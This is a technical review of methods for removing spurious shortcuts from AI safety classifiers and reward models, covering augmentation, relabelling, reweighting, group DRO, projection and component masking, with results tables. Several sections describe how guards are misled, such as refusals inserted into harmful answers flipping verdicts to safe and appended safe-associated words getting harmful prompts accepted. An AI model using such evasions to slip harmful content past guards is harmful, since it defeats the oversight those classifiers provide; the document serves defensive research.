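Counterfactual augmentation adds altered copies of existing examples to the training data. The developer can change the suspected feature and keep the label, for example by inserting a refusal into instructions for making a bomb and still labeling the text harmful. This trains the classifier to ignore the refusal. To train it to respond to the content, the developer can also keep the refusal, replace the bomb instructions with instructions for making bread, and change the label to harmless.

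Inserting refusals only into harmful answers would create a new clue, because a refusal followed by an answer would always mean harm. The developer should insert them into harmless answers as well. Copying every compliant response to a harmful prompt in WildGuardMix and inserting a refusal into each copy would add 8,341 harmful and 2,294 harmless texts. Harmless texts would then make up 61% of the texts with a refusal, down from 100%. But 78% of the copies would be harmful, so the developer would also need more harmless answers to copy.

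Rewriting a text in another writer's style is harder than inserting a sentence, because the rewrite may change the content too. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, studied this problem in hospital notes and restaurant reviews, using the language models of the time. In hospitals, certain caregivers tend to see patients with certain conditions, so a classifier can use a caregiver's writing style to predict the diagnosis. Ideally, the training data would include every patient's note as each caregiver would have written it. With N notes and K caregivers, the loss would be

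L(h) = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(h(xᵢ(c)), yᵢ),

where xᵢ(c) is note i in the version by caregiver c, and yᵢ is the diagnosis, which is the same in all K versions.

Since these versions don't exist, a model has to estimate them. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A language model that imitates this caregiver may invent blood-pressure readings, changing the evidence for the diagnosis as well as the style. Feder and colleagues' method, CATO, reduces this risk by matching similar examples. To rewrite a review, it shows the language model other reviews that have similar ratings but differ in the spurious feature. For hospital notes, it uses numerical representations of the notes. It finds a similar patient whose later note was written by the other caregiver, calculates the change from that patient's earlier note to the later one, and adds this change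 to an earlier note about the original patient.

Matching would fail on a safety dataset in which model A wrote only harmful texts. A language model told to imitate A might make the text more harmful, and the dataset would contain no harmless texts by A to give it as examples instead.

Feder and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage from bad rewrites. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's error on data where the feature and the label are independent is at most

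E + √(log(1/δ)/N) + D + λ.

Here E is the error on the augmented training data, and D is the average distance between the distributions of estimated and true rewrites. The last term, λ, is how much higher the error of the best classifier for the augmented data is than that of the best possible classifier. More notes shrink the square-root term but not D or λ, so a larger dataset does not make up for systematically wrong rewrites.

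In the restaurant experiment, the classifier predicted the overall rating, and the spurious feature was whether the review mentioned food. The team selected reviews so that the two had a correlation of 0.72.

| Training data | Accuracy, original dataset | Accuracy, spurious version |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| More weight on rare combinations | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Extra generated reviews, no matching | 0.80 | 0.62 |
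| CATO | 0.84 | 0.75 |

CATO recovered about half of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on the original dataset by about one point. When the team generated extra reviews without matching, accuracy fell on both versions. When they trained on one collection of hospital notes and tested on notes from another hospital, CATO raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 on one task.

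In a simulation, the team moved the spurious feature only part of the way to its new value. This lowered accuracy when the correlation was strong, but augmentation still did better than the other methods when the average shift was a fifth of the correct size, so incomplete rewrites can be useful. The simulated errors were the same in both classes, so the simulation did not cover rewrites that leave a new trace in one class.

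### The safe responses added to Aegis 2.0

The 5,200 safe responses that Gemma wrote for Aegis 2.0 were also a repair, meant to offset a shortage of refusals. To measure their effect, Ghosh and colleagues trained a guard based on Llama-3.1-8B with and without them. The table gives F1 averaged over three training runs.

| Test set | With the additions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 0.770 | 0.759 |
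| WildGuardMix, prompts | 0.821 | 0.833 |
| WildGuardMix, responses | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| XSTest, responses | 0.883 | 0.847 |
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 0.868 | 0.870 |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 0.866 | 0.876 |

The additions raised F1 on two tests and lowered it on four. Ghosh and colleagues describe the refusal data as an important improvement, but only the 3.6-point gain on XSTest is large compared with the other differences.

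These tests do not measure how the guard reacts to an inserted refusal. Feng and colleagues found low flip rates for guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data, but this is only suggestive evidence that the additions helped, because those guards differ from the others in more than their data. Running the same test on Ghosh and colleagues' two guards would be much more informative, because they share a base model and differ only in the 5,200 responses.

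### How a repair creates a new marker

If one model supplies all the added examples for one class, as Gemma did for Aegis 2.0, that model's style becomes a new marker for the class.

A new marker can appear even when the added examples make the dataset look balanced. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) explains how this happens in image classification. Suppose most photographs of waterbirds show water and most of landbirds show land. A developer generates pictures of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water until all four combinations are equally common. A real picture with water still usually shows a waterbird, but a generated picture with water usually shows a landbird. A network that can tell real pictures from generated ones can therefore still use the background to predict the bird.

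The same thing can happen with the marker that agreed with the label 95% of the time. To balance that dataset, a developer would add 4,500 texts to each of the two small cells:

| | Marker present | Marker absent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,750 original | 250 original, 4,500 added |
| Harmless | 250 original, 4,500 added | 4,750 original |

The marker alone now predicts the label no better than chance, but a classifier that can recognise the added texts can treat the marker as a sign of harm in original texts and a sign of safety in added ones. This rule is correct for 9,500 of the 10,000 original texts and all 9,000 added ones, or 97.4% in total. The shortcut is more accurate than before the repair, and a table of marker against label would not reveal it.

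Qraitem and colleagues prove that if the real pictures in a dataset are biased, no choice of generated pictures to add can fully remove the bias as long as the generated pictures are distinguishable from the real ones. Adding pictures doesn't change the proportions among the real ones, so the background still predicts the class among the real pictures.

Their solution is to train the network in two stages, first on generated pictures, with every combination equally common, and then on real pictures alone. Within each stage all the pictures have the same origin, so recognising the origin doesn't help. The real pictures are still biased, so the network can pick up the old shortcut in the second stage, and the team also used training methods that counteract it. On three image datasets, the two-stage method improved worst-group accuracy by up to 20% over earlier methods. The generator was Stable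 Diffusion 1.4, an early model whose pictures may be easier to recognise as generated than those of newer models.

To apply this to a guard, the developer would need generated examples of both classes. The Gemma-generated responses added to Aegis 2.0 would not be enough because they are all safe, and a training stage with only safe responses would train the guard to call everything safe. Another option is to have one model rewrite every text, original and added, so that they all have its style. The developer should then check whether a classifier can still tell the added texts from the originals.

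### Relabelling responses separately from prompts

Correcting labels can matter more than adding examples. In Aegis 2.0, annotators labeled whole conversations, so a refusal could be labeled "unsafe" because the request was dangerous. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a guard model on these labels instead of the jury's labels for responses, its F1 on responses fell from at least 0.75 to 0.51 on WildGuardMix and from at least 0.79 to 0.52 on XSTest. Adding 5,200 responses generated by Gemma changed F1 on the same tests by less than 0.04.

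The jury may have introduced its own bias, because the team chose the jury's models and prompts by how well their labels correlated with WildGuard's. Feng and colleagues found that inserted refusals misled WildGuard more often than any other guard they tested, so a jury selected for agreement with WildGuard may share this weakness.

### Recombining responses across prompts

When a reward model labels or selects the data, the developer can retrain it to rely less on irrelevant features. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) start with examples that each have a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, then pair prompts with responses to other prompts.

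1. Take the preferred and rejected responses from two other randomly chosen prompts.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own two responses with each of the four borrowed ones, and label its own response the winner. This makes eight pairs.
3. Pair the borrowed responses with each other and label every pair a tie. This makes six more.
4. Score a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model, and keep those where its predicted probability is wrong by at least 0.2.
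5. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the new ones that remain.

Suppose 30% of preferred responses and 10% of rejected ones open with an apology. In the eight pairs from step 2, about 20% of both winners and losers do, because originally preferred and rejected responses appear equally often in each group. Including the original pair makes the shares 21.1% and 18.9%, so the gap falls from 20 points to about 2 before any filtering. Liu and colleagues argue that the new pairs eliminate the influence of such artefacts, but the original pairs still leave a weak correlation in the combined data.

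The developer does not need to know which feature is spurious, because the recombination balances all features of the responses at once. To test this, the team added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in training. When choosing among several candidates, the new reward model picked responses with this phrase less often than an ordinary reward model did.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The gains came from difficult chat questions and safety, while accuracy on reasoning fell by four points.

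The labelling rules work better for helpfulness than for safety. Suppose someone asks how to make a bomb, and the rejected response gives instructions. Step 2 ranks these instructions above a cake recipe borrowed from another prompt because they answer the question. It also ranks them above a borrowed refusal, even though "I can't help with that" is a good answer to both prompts. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected response is still acceptable, which is often false in safety data. A developer could avoid the problem by leaving out new pairs in which a harmful response would be ranked higher.

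### Changing one quality at a time

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2026), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues add pairs of answers that differ in a chosen aspect of quality. In their method, CROME, a language model lists what makes an answer to a given prompt good, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then rewrites good answers to be worse in one of these respects, and bad answers to be better. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the better version is the winner.

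A rewrite can change irrelevant features as well. A more accurate answer may also be longer, for example. CROME therefore also shows pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

ℓ = −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points, so the reward model learns to give no credit for length or style when neither answer fits the question. As in RRM, the team kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was uncertain about.

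The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent. Both teams used Gemma-2-9B as the base model, but with different preference data.

| Experiment and method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary | 80.61 | 97.77 | 51.54 | 78.54 | 94.58 |
| Liu and colleagues, RRM | 84.15 | 96.51 | 65.57 | 83.90 | 90.62 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, ordinary | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
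| Srivastava and colleagues, RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, CROME | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |

RRM's average gain was 3.5 points in its own paper but only 1.3 in the later one, where it lowered accuracy on safety. But with reward models that score each response separately, Srivastava and colleagues found that RRM raised safety accuracy from 69.30% to 73.13%. Its effect on safety judgements evidently depends on the data and the type of reward model. CROME improved safety accuracy in both settings. It also improved accuracy on 21 of 23 kinds of text change that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing, but lost 31 points on one of the other two.

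CROME's performance depends on the language model that lists the qualities. When the team replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the smaller Gemma-3-27B, average accuracy fell from 87.84% to 85.15%. When they used five irrelevant features, such as emoji and length, as the qualities, the gains largely disappeared. If the language model listed an apology as a quality of a good answer, CROME would add a preference for apologies to the training data.

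The ties also cause a problem for safety labels, because CROME and RRM both assume that an answer loses its value when the question changes. That is true of helpfulness, but harm often doesn't depend on the question. Instructions for a weapon are still harmful under an unrelated question about computer cables, so they should not tie with a harmless answer. A developer who wants to label harm would have to restrict the ties to pairs in which both answers are harmful or both are harmless.

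### Removing a feature from the reward model's activations

Fein and colleagues change a trained reward model without retraining it, using a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. To remove a bias against uncertainty, they take answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They record the activations from which the reward model computes its score, average them for each version and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p. For every new response, they replace the activations h with

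h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

where α sets how much of the feature to remove. At α = 1, the new activations have no component along p, so the score can no longer depend on it. The developer then uses the changed reward model to score the dataset again.

The method worked for length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. In the oldest reward model, the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to each mathematics question, the average strength of this correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of chosen answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after removing length or position and did not change after removing uncertainty. Fein and colleagues treat this as no meaningful loss, although by their test, a drop of almost five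 points would also have qualified.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. The team measured the correlation between each reward model's preferred level of confidence and the correctness of the answer. For one model, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half removal left it unchanged. A developer therefore has to tune α for each reward model on data with reliable labels.

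The method did not fix the tendency to agree with the user. Removing the corresponding direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but it had side effects such as less agreement with correct ones. Fein and colleagues also classify sensitivity to a particular model's style as resistant to this kind of repair, which is a serious limitation for generated data. The method might work for apologies, because an apology is more like an expression of uncertainty than a whole writing style, but they did not test this.

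### Choosing texts for people to relabel

Human relabelling can correct a judge's errors without assuming how they arose, but it matters which texts are relabelled. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 texts, half harmful and half safe, and 2% of each class open with an apology. The judge from the earlier example misses 60% of harmful texts that open with an apology and 10% of other harmful texts, and wrongly flags 5% of safe texts.

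| Judge's label | Apology | Texts | Wrong labels | Expected in a random sample of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 46,550 | 5.3% | 186 |
| Safe | No | 51,450 | 9.5% | 206 |
| Harmful | Yes | 450 | 11.1% | 2 |
| Safe | Yes | 1,550 | 38.7% | 6 |

A random sample of 400 texts would contain about six from the cell where the judge does worst. If two of those six had wrong labels, the 95% confidence interval for that cell's error rate would run from 4% to 78%. If people instead labeled 100 texts from each of the four cells, they would find about 39 errors in the worst cell, and the interval would run from about 30% to 49%.

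A developer could proceed as follows:

1. List the features that the audit or the controlled edits made suspect, including the writer of the text.
2. Divide the texts into cells by the judge's label and each feature in turn. Five yes-or-no features give 20 overlapping cells, which is far more manageable than the 64 cells of a full crossing.
3. Draw about 100 texts at random from each cell, or all of them if there are fewer.
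4. Mix the texts and give them to at least two people, with the written policy but without the judge's labels.
5. Compare the error rates between cells. Where the rate is high, relabel the whole cell or remove it.

Correcting only the sampled texts would fix 39 of the 600 errors in the worst cell. Relabelling the whole cell would take 1,550 judgements, covering less than 2% of the dataset. Removing the cell would take less work, but it would also discard 950 correctly labelled safe texts. Apologies would then appear almost only under the harmful label, creating the opposite spurious correlation.

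The developer also needs to weight each cell's error rate by its share of the dataset when estimating the judge's overall error rate, which comes to 8%. A simple average of the four rates gives 16%, which is too high because the worst cell is small but counts as much as the others.

Apologies may also influence people. To check, the developer can remove the apology from half of the copies before people label them, then compare the labels. If people call the same harmful text safe more often when it includes the apology, their labels share the judge's bias, and the developer should use the labels for the versions without the apology.

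This plan can only reveal errors that correlate with a feature on the list. To look for others, the developer can also have people label a smaller random sample of the whole dataset, then read the texts where their labels differ from the judge's and look for shared features.

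## Repairing the training procedure or the finished classifier

A developer who cannot generate or relabel enough examples can change how the classifier learns from the existing data, or correct the classifier after training. Some methods require the developer to know the suspected feature and its value for every training example. Others need only each example's source, and a few need neither. Most of these methods were developed for image classification and natural language inference, so their published results are only indirect evidence of how well they work on safety classifiers.

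### When the feature is known for every example

Reweighting makes rare combinations of feature and label count for more in the training loss. Each example gets the weight

w(y, s) = p(y)p(s) / p(y, s),

where y is its label, s is the value of the suspected feature, and p(y, s) is the share of examples with that combination. The numerator is the share the combination would have if feature and label were independent. In the dataset where a marker agrees with the label 95% of the time, half the texts are harmful and half contain the marker, so the numerator is 0.25 everywhere.

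| | Texts | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, marker | 4,750 | 0.526 | 2,500 |
| Harmful, no marker | 250 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Harmless, marker | 250 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Harmless, no marker | 4,750 | 0.526 | 2,500 |

The rule "marker means harmful" is now right on only half of the weighted data, but 500 texts carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information. It falls from 10,000 to 1,900. Discarding texts until each cell had 250 would leave only 1,000 texts. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) mentions the simpler option of balancing the classes, which would change nothing here because the classes are already the same size.

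Reweighting also magnifies labelling errors. If annotators flipped 1% of the labels at random, about 48 of the 4,750 harmful texts with the marker would move into the small cell of harmless texts with the marker. They would make up 16% of that cell, and each would get a weight of more than 8.

Reweighting cannot fix an empty cell, because p(y, s) is zero. WildGuardMix has no refusals labelled harmful, so no weights can stop a refusal from predicting the safe label in that dataset. GR-Train has 114 refusals labelled harmful among its 43,074 responses to harmful prompts. By the formula, each would get a weight of about 83, and the effective sample size would shrink to about 2,200. With weights that large, a few mislabelled responses among the 114 could seriously harm the classifier.

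A classifier that fits every training example perfectly defeats reweighting too, since a weighted sum of zero losses is still zero. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, has the same weakness. It looks for the classifier parameters θ that minimise the average loss of the worst group:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

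where g is a group, such as harmful texts without the marker, and n_g is its size. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to the groups that currently do worst. The developer needs group labels for the training data, but the finished classifier doesn't need them in use.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA (photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender) and MultiNLI, where words such as "never" correlate with the "contradiction" label. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

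| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Standard, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Without early stopping, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. With it, the method gained at least 12 points over standard training on all three datasets but lost about one to four points in average accuracy. Early stopping keeps the network from memorising the exceptions, so the network has to learn a rule that also works on them. A strong penalty on large weights did the same for the image networks but not for the language model, so early stopping is the better starting point for a guard.

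Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 15.4 points from training to testing in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. In the marker dataset, this term would be 4.4 times as large for a cell of 250 texts as for one of 4,750.

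Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, deals with small groups by retraining only the last layer. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. Split the training data into two parts.
2. Train the whole network on one part.
3. Freeze every layer except the last.
4. Retrain the last layer on the other part, with more emphasis on the groups that do worst.

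The network may have memorised the exceptions it trained on, in which case the last layer can learn little from them. The network has not seen the exceptions in the other part. Nguyen reports that the method consistently compared favourably with group DRO on image and text benchmarks. It cannot recover information about harm that the frozen layers have discarded. It is also less useful for linear probes, because a probe is already a single layer on top of a frozen model.

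A generation pipeline can sometimes record which part of an example is irrelevant. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use such records in image classification. An image model edits the background of a photograph, and a mask M is 0 for the pixels that changed and 1 for the rest. The training loss is

L = L_class + α‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇ₓf_y(x)‖²,

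where L_class is the usual loss and f_y(x) is the score for the correct class. The gradient ∇ₓf_y(x) measures how strongly each pixel affects that score, and the mask restricts the penalty to the edited pixels. A larger α makes the classifier ignore the background more strictly.

On Waterbirds, edited pictures alone gave an accuracy of 71.4%, and adding the penalty raised it to 80.7% on average. The article's text puts the gain at 9.6 points, slightly more than its table supports. These accuracies are over all pictures, not for the worst group. On two other datasets the gain was less than one point. In a test of locating birds in pictures, the penalty helped only with the correct mask, which raised the score from 62.3% to 65.1%. A random mask lowered it to 60.5%, and penalising every pixel lowered it to 61.1%.

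A script that inserts refusals into training texts could likewise record the words it inserts, and the penalty could then apply to those words. A generating model's style can't be tied to particular words in this way, because it is present throughout the text.

### When only the source is known

Developers often know which dataset or model an example came from but not which of its features the classifier uses. Two older methods try to remove everything that identifies the source.

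Adversarial domain training attaches two classifiers to the same internal representation of the text. One predicts harm and the other predicts the source. The source classifier learns to do its job as well as it can, while the rest of the network learns to minimise

L_harm − λL_source,

where the two terms are the classifiers' losses and λ sets how much weight to put on hiding the source. If training succeeds, the representation still reveals harm but no longer reveals where the text came from.

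Subspace projection works on the activations of a model that stays unchanged:

1. Train a linear classifier to identify the source of each example.
2. Find the k directions in activation space that this classifier relies on most.
3. Remove the activations' components along those directions.
4. Train the probe on what remains.

If the columns of U are these k directions, written as perpendicular unit vectors, the new activations are h′ = h − UUᵀh. Fein and colleagues used the one-direction version on reward models.

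Both methods assume that a text's source can be separated from whether it is harmful. If model A wrote every harmful text and model B wrote every safe one, removing information about the writer from the representation also removes information about the label.

The probes for malicious prompts had done worse on held-out datasets than in cross-validation, so Fomin tried seven standard fixes, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. The table shows how much each fix changed the overall held-out result, in percentage points.

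| Fix | Change |
|---|---|
| Switching off 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Adversarial domain training | +0.4 |
| Balancing the two classes | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Weights of 1/√n for a dataset of size n | −0.5 |
| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Weights of 1/n for a dataset of size n | −1.0 |
| Subspace projection | −1.75 |

None of them closed the gap, which is 8.4 points for Llama and 8.0 for Gemma. The comparison is rough, because the gap is in AUC and the changes appear to be in accuracy. Even the best result may be overstated, because Fomin seems to have used all the datasets, including those that served as test sets, to identify the 22 features. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 13 points on one dataset but lowered it by 9 on another, and Fomin found no settings that both helped overall and gave consistent results across runs.

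The reweighting results provide little evidence about the formula p(y)p(s)/p(y, s), because Fomin's weights depend on the size of each dataset, not on how its label and source are connected. With weights of 1/n, the 546 prompts in Deepset count as much as the 15,000 in the largest dataset, but a dataset of purely malicious prompts remains purely malicious. The formula would fail on 11 of the 17 datasets, because each has only one label, which leaves the cell for the other label empty. The trial also did not include group DRO, and Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive.

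Projection did the most harm, probably because the directions that identify a dataset also carry information about malice. The 16 directions that Fomin removed are the ones that partly overlap with the probe's weights. Suppose malicious prompts differ from harmless ones by 3 units along a source direction and by 4 units along a perpendicular direction. Projection reduces the total distance between them from 5 to 4. An attack that differed from harmless prompts only along the source direction would become indistinguishable from them.

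The results by dataset fit this account. Accuracy fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent and rose by 21.4 on LLMail, although both contain prompt injections. Removing 16 random directions lowered the overall result by 0.02 points on average, so the loss did not come from having fewer dimensions. Fomin says the overlap is consistent with the results but does not prove the cause.

### When nobody has recorded the feature or the source

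Without either kind of information, a developer can use a classifier's own mistakes to look for exceptions to a shortcut. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a classifier in the standard way, but stop before it can memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong in an error set E.
3. Train a new classifier on a dataset that contains each example in E λ times and every other example once.

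The final classifier therefore minimises

λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Suppose the initial classifier learns only the marker from the dataset of 10,000 texts. The error set then contains exactly the 500 exceptions, and λ = 19 gives the same relative weights as the reweighting formula, although nobody recorded the marker.

Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average and lowered average accuracy by 4.2. It closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. But Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues needed a small validation set with group labels to choose λ and the stopping point, and they found these labels essential. A developer who does not know what the feature is cannot make such a set. With a few group labels, a developer can also train a model to predict the rest and then use group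 DRO, an approach that *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* lists as Spread Spurious Attribute.

The method can fail on generated safety data in two ways. If the writer predicts the label perfectly, a classifier that recognises the writer makes no errors, so E is empty. And if a biased LLM judge labelled the data, E may consist of the judge's mistakes. In the earlier example of a judge misled by apologies, the judge mislabels 2,000 of 10,000 texts, and those 2,000 would make up E for a perfect detector of harm. Retraining with many copies of these texts would teach the new classifier the judge's bias.

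Changing the training objective also requires no knowledge of the feature. Developers usually train guards by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce the correct output. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from responses marked as good or bad. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared the three on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using training data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern. The table shows average accuracy at 10% and then at 90%.

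| Task and pattern in the correct answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, a particular word appears | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics, the answer is between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions about a document, a date appears | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a document, always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

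No method was best on every task. DPO and KTO did better in mathematics, while SFT did better on most questions about documents but performed far worse when 90% of the correct answers were "no answer". The word and date patterns, which most resemble a stock phrase in safety data, changed accuracy by less than three points. This is only weak reassurance for guards, because the models tested wrote answers, and an answer with an unnecessary date can still be correct. A model could therefore have learned the pattern without losing accuracy, whereas a classifier that relies on such a pattern gives the wrong verdict whenever the pattern points to the wrong label.

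### Subtracting the score of a shuffled text

Some repairs leave the classifier's weights alone and correct its output. Tasawong and colleagues used counterfactual inference, an existing technique, to reduce WildGuard's reliance on keywords. They shuffle the words of a prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and give the result to the guard. The score of the shuffled prompt is an estimate of how much the words alone contribute. The corrected score is

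f_CFI(x) = f(x) − αλf(do(x)),

where f(x) is the guard's score before its conversion into a probability, do(x) is the shuffled prompt, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of the prompt's words that the training data associate with a label.

In a hypothetical example, a guard flags prompts that score above 0, and αλ is 0.3. A harmless command scores 0.3, and its shuffled version scores 1.2 because it contains words such as "write" and "create". The corrected score is 0.3 − (0.3 × 1.2) = −0.06, so the guard passes the command. A harmful command with the same shuffled score would still be flagged if it originally scored 2.0, since its corrected score would be 1.64, but it would pass if it originally scored 0.3.

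The results show the same trade-off. They are averages over six benchmarks, in percent.

| Correction | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| Harm-associated words, α = 0.4 | 92.2 | 71.5 | 80.5 |
| Harm-associated words, α = 0.6 | 90.9 | 72.7 | 80.8 |
| Harm-associated words, α = 1.0 | 86.3 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Safe-associated words, α = 1.0 | 95.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |

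At α = 0.6, F1 rises by 1.2 points, but the guard misses 9.1% of harmful prompts instead of 6.4%. Raising the guard's threshold would also trade recall for precision, without running the guard twice on every prompt. The gain in F1 is too small to show that counterfactual inference is better than raising the threshold. Shuffling also keeps words that indicate harm, such as the name of a nerve agent, so the subtraction removes some valid evidence along with the shortcut.

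Tasawong and colleagues tested the correction only on WildGuard, whose training data are public. NemoGuard might need it more, since it accepted up to 135 of 683 harmful prompts when they appended words associated with the safe label, while WildGuard accepted up to 20. They conclude that the correction does not make a guard understand intent, and recommend dealing with shortcuts during training.

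### Switching off the components behind the refusal shortcut

Feng and colleagues searched the guards for the components that make a harmful answer seem safe when it contains a refusal. A language model has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, which process the information at each token. The method, sparse component masking, gives each head and neuron a gate that is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). The guard can then run in two versions. The retained version uses the gate values, M, and the complementary version uses 1 − M, which turns on exactly the components that M turns off.

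Training adjusts only the gates, and the guard's weights stay fixed. The loss has one term for each version and a third that limits how many components the method removes:

L = 10·CE(G_M(x_corr), y_corr) + CE(G_{1−M}(x_sc), y_sc) + 10·L_sparse.

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting an output. The retained version G_M learns to reproduce the original guard's normal outputs y_corr on ordinary examples x_corr. The complementary version G_{1−M} learns to reproduce the guard's mistakes y_sc on harmful responses with an inserted refusal, x_sc. Components responsible for the mistakes therefore tend to end up in the complementary version. The team then switches these components off permanently, and the finished guard runs at its original speed.

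For most guards, the team used 300 cases from WildGuardMix's training data in which an inserted refusal had flipped a correct verdict. To preserve normal behaviour, the team added 75 real refusals and 75 compliant responses from the same data. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning, so comparing a response with and without a refusal would have mixed differences in reasoning into the training signal. For this guard, the team instead paired two versions of the same response, one with an inserted refusal that flipped the verdict and one with an inserted refusal that did not.

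They applied the method to seven guards, leaving out the two trained on Aegis 2.0 data, whose verdicts had hardly been affected by refusals. On WildGuardMix's test set, the average flip rate for refusals at the start of a response fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The last column below, calculated from the published recall and F1, shows how many of the 1,406 harmless responses each guard wrongly flagged.

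| Guard | Flip rate | Recall | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% → 2.9% | 67.4% → 72.0% | 29 → 47 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% → 11.7% | 74.1% → 76.6% | 42 → 70 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% → 8.5% | 75.5% → 78.0% | 42 → 44 |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 18.1% → 0.4% | 64.2% → 77.3% | 79 → 168 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 6.4% → 0.4% | 62.4% → 77.3% | 37 → 90 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 8.9% → 0.4% | 76.6% → 73.4% | 68 → 75 |
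| Qwen3Guard-8B | 6.0% → 0.0% | 81.2% → 82.3% | 69 → 72 |

Feng and colleagues report that masking largely preserved normal performance, with average F1 falling by only 0.3 points. But average F1 doesn't show that both LlamaGuard3 models caught many more harmful responses after masking and more than doubled their false positives. A guard that flags more of everything is harder to flip, so part of these models' improvement may have come from a general bias towards "harmful". Such a bias doesn't explain the result for Qwen3Guard-8B, whose flip rate fell to zero while its false positives barely changed.

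The repair also reduced flip rates in situations outside its training. The team had trained only with refusals inserted at the start of responses, but the average flip rate also fell for refusals inserted in the middle (from 7.7% to 2.3%) and at the end (from 12.2% to 2.8%). For refusals at the start, the average rate fell from 20.4% to 4.1% on a second dataset, Aegis 2.0, and from 17.0% to 4.0% on a third, BeaverTails. The same components seem to be involved in all these cases. However, the tests used the same three refusals as the training, so the repair remains untested on other wordings.

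Exceptions included GuardReasoner-1B, which became slightly easier to flip with a refusal at the end (from 5.3% to 5.7%), and Qwen3Guard-0.6B, which lost 3.2 points of recall. On the separate task of recognising real refusals, WildGuard's recall fell from 98.0% to 93.1%, although its F1 rose. Masking only neurons in WildGuard reduced the flip rate to zero, but recall on unedited harmful responses dropped to 30.1%. Masking only attention heads left the flip rate at 16.0%, so a developer who compared only flip rates would have chosen the neuron-only version despite its low recall.

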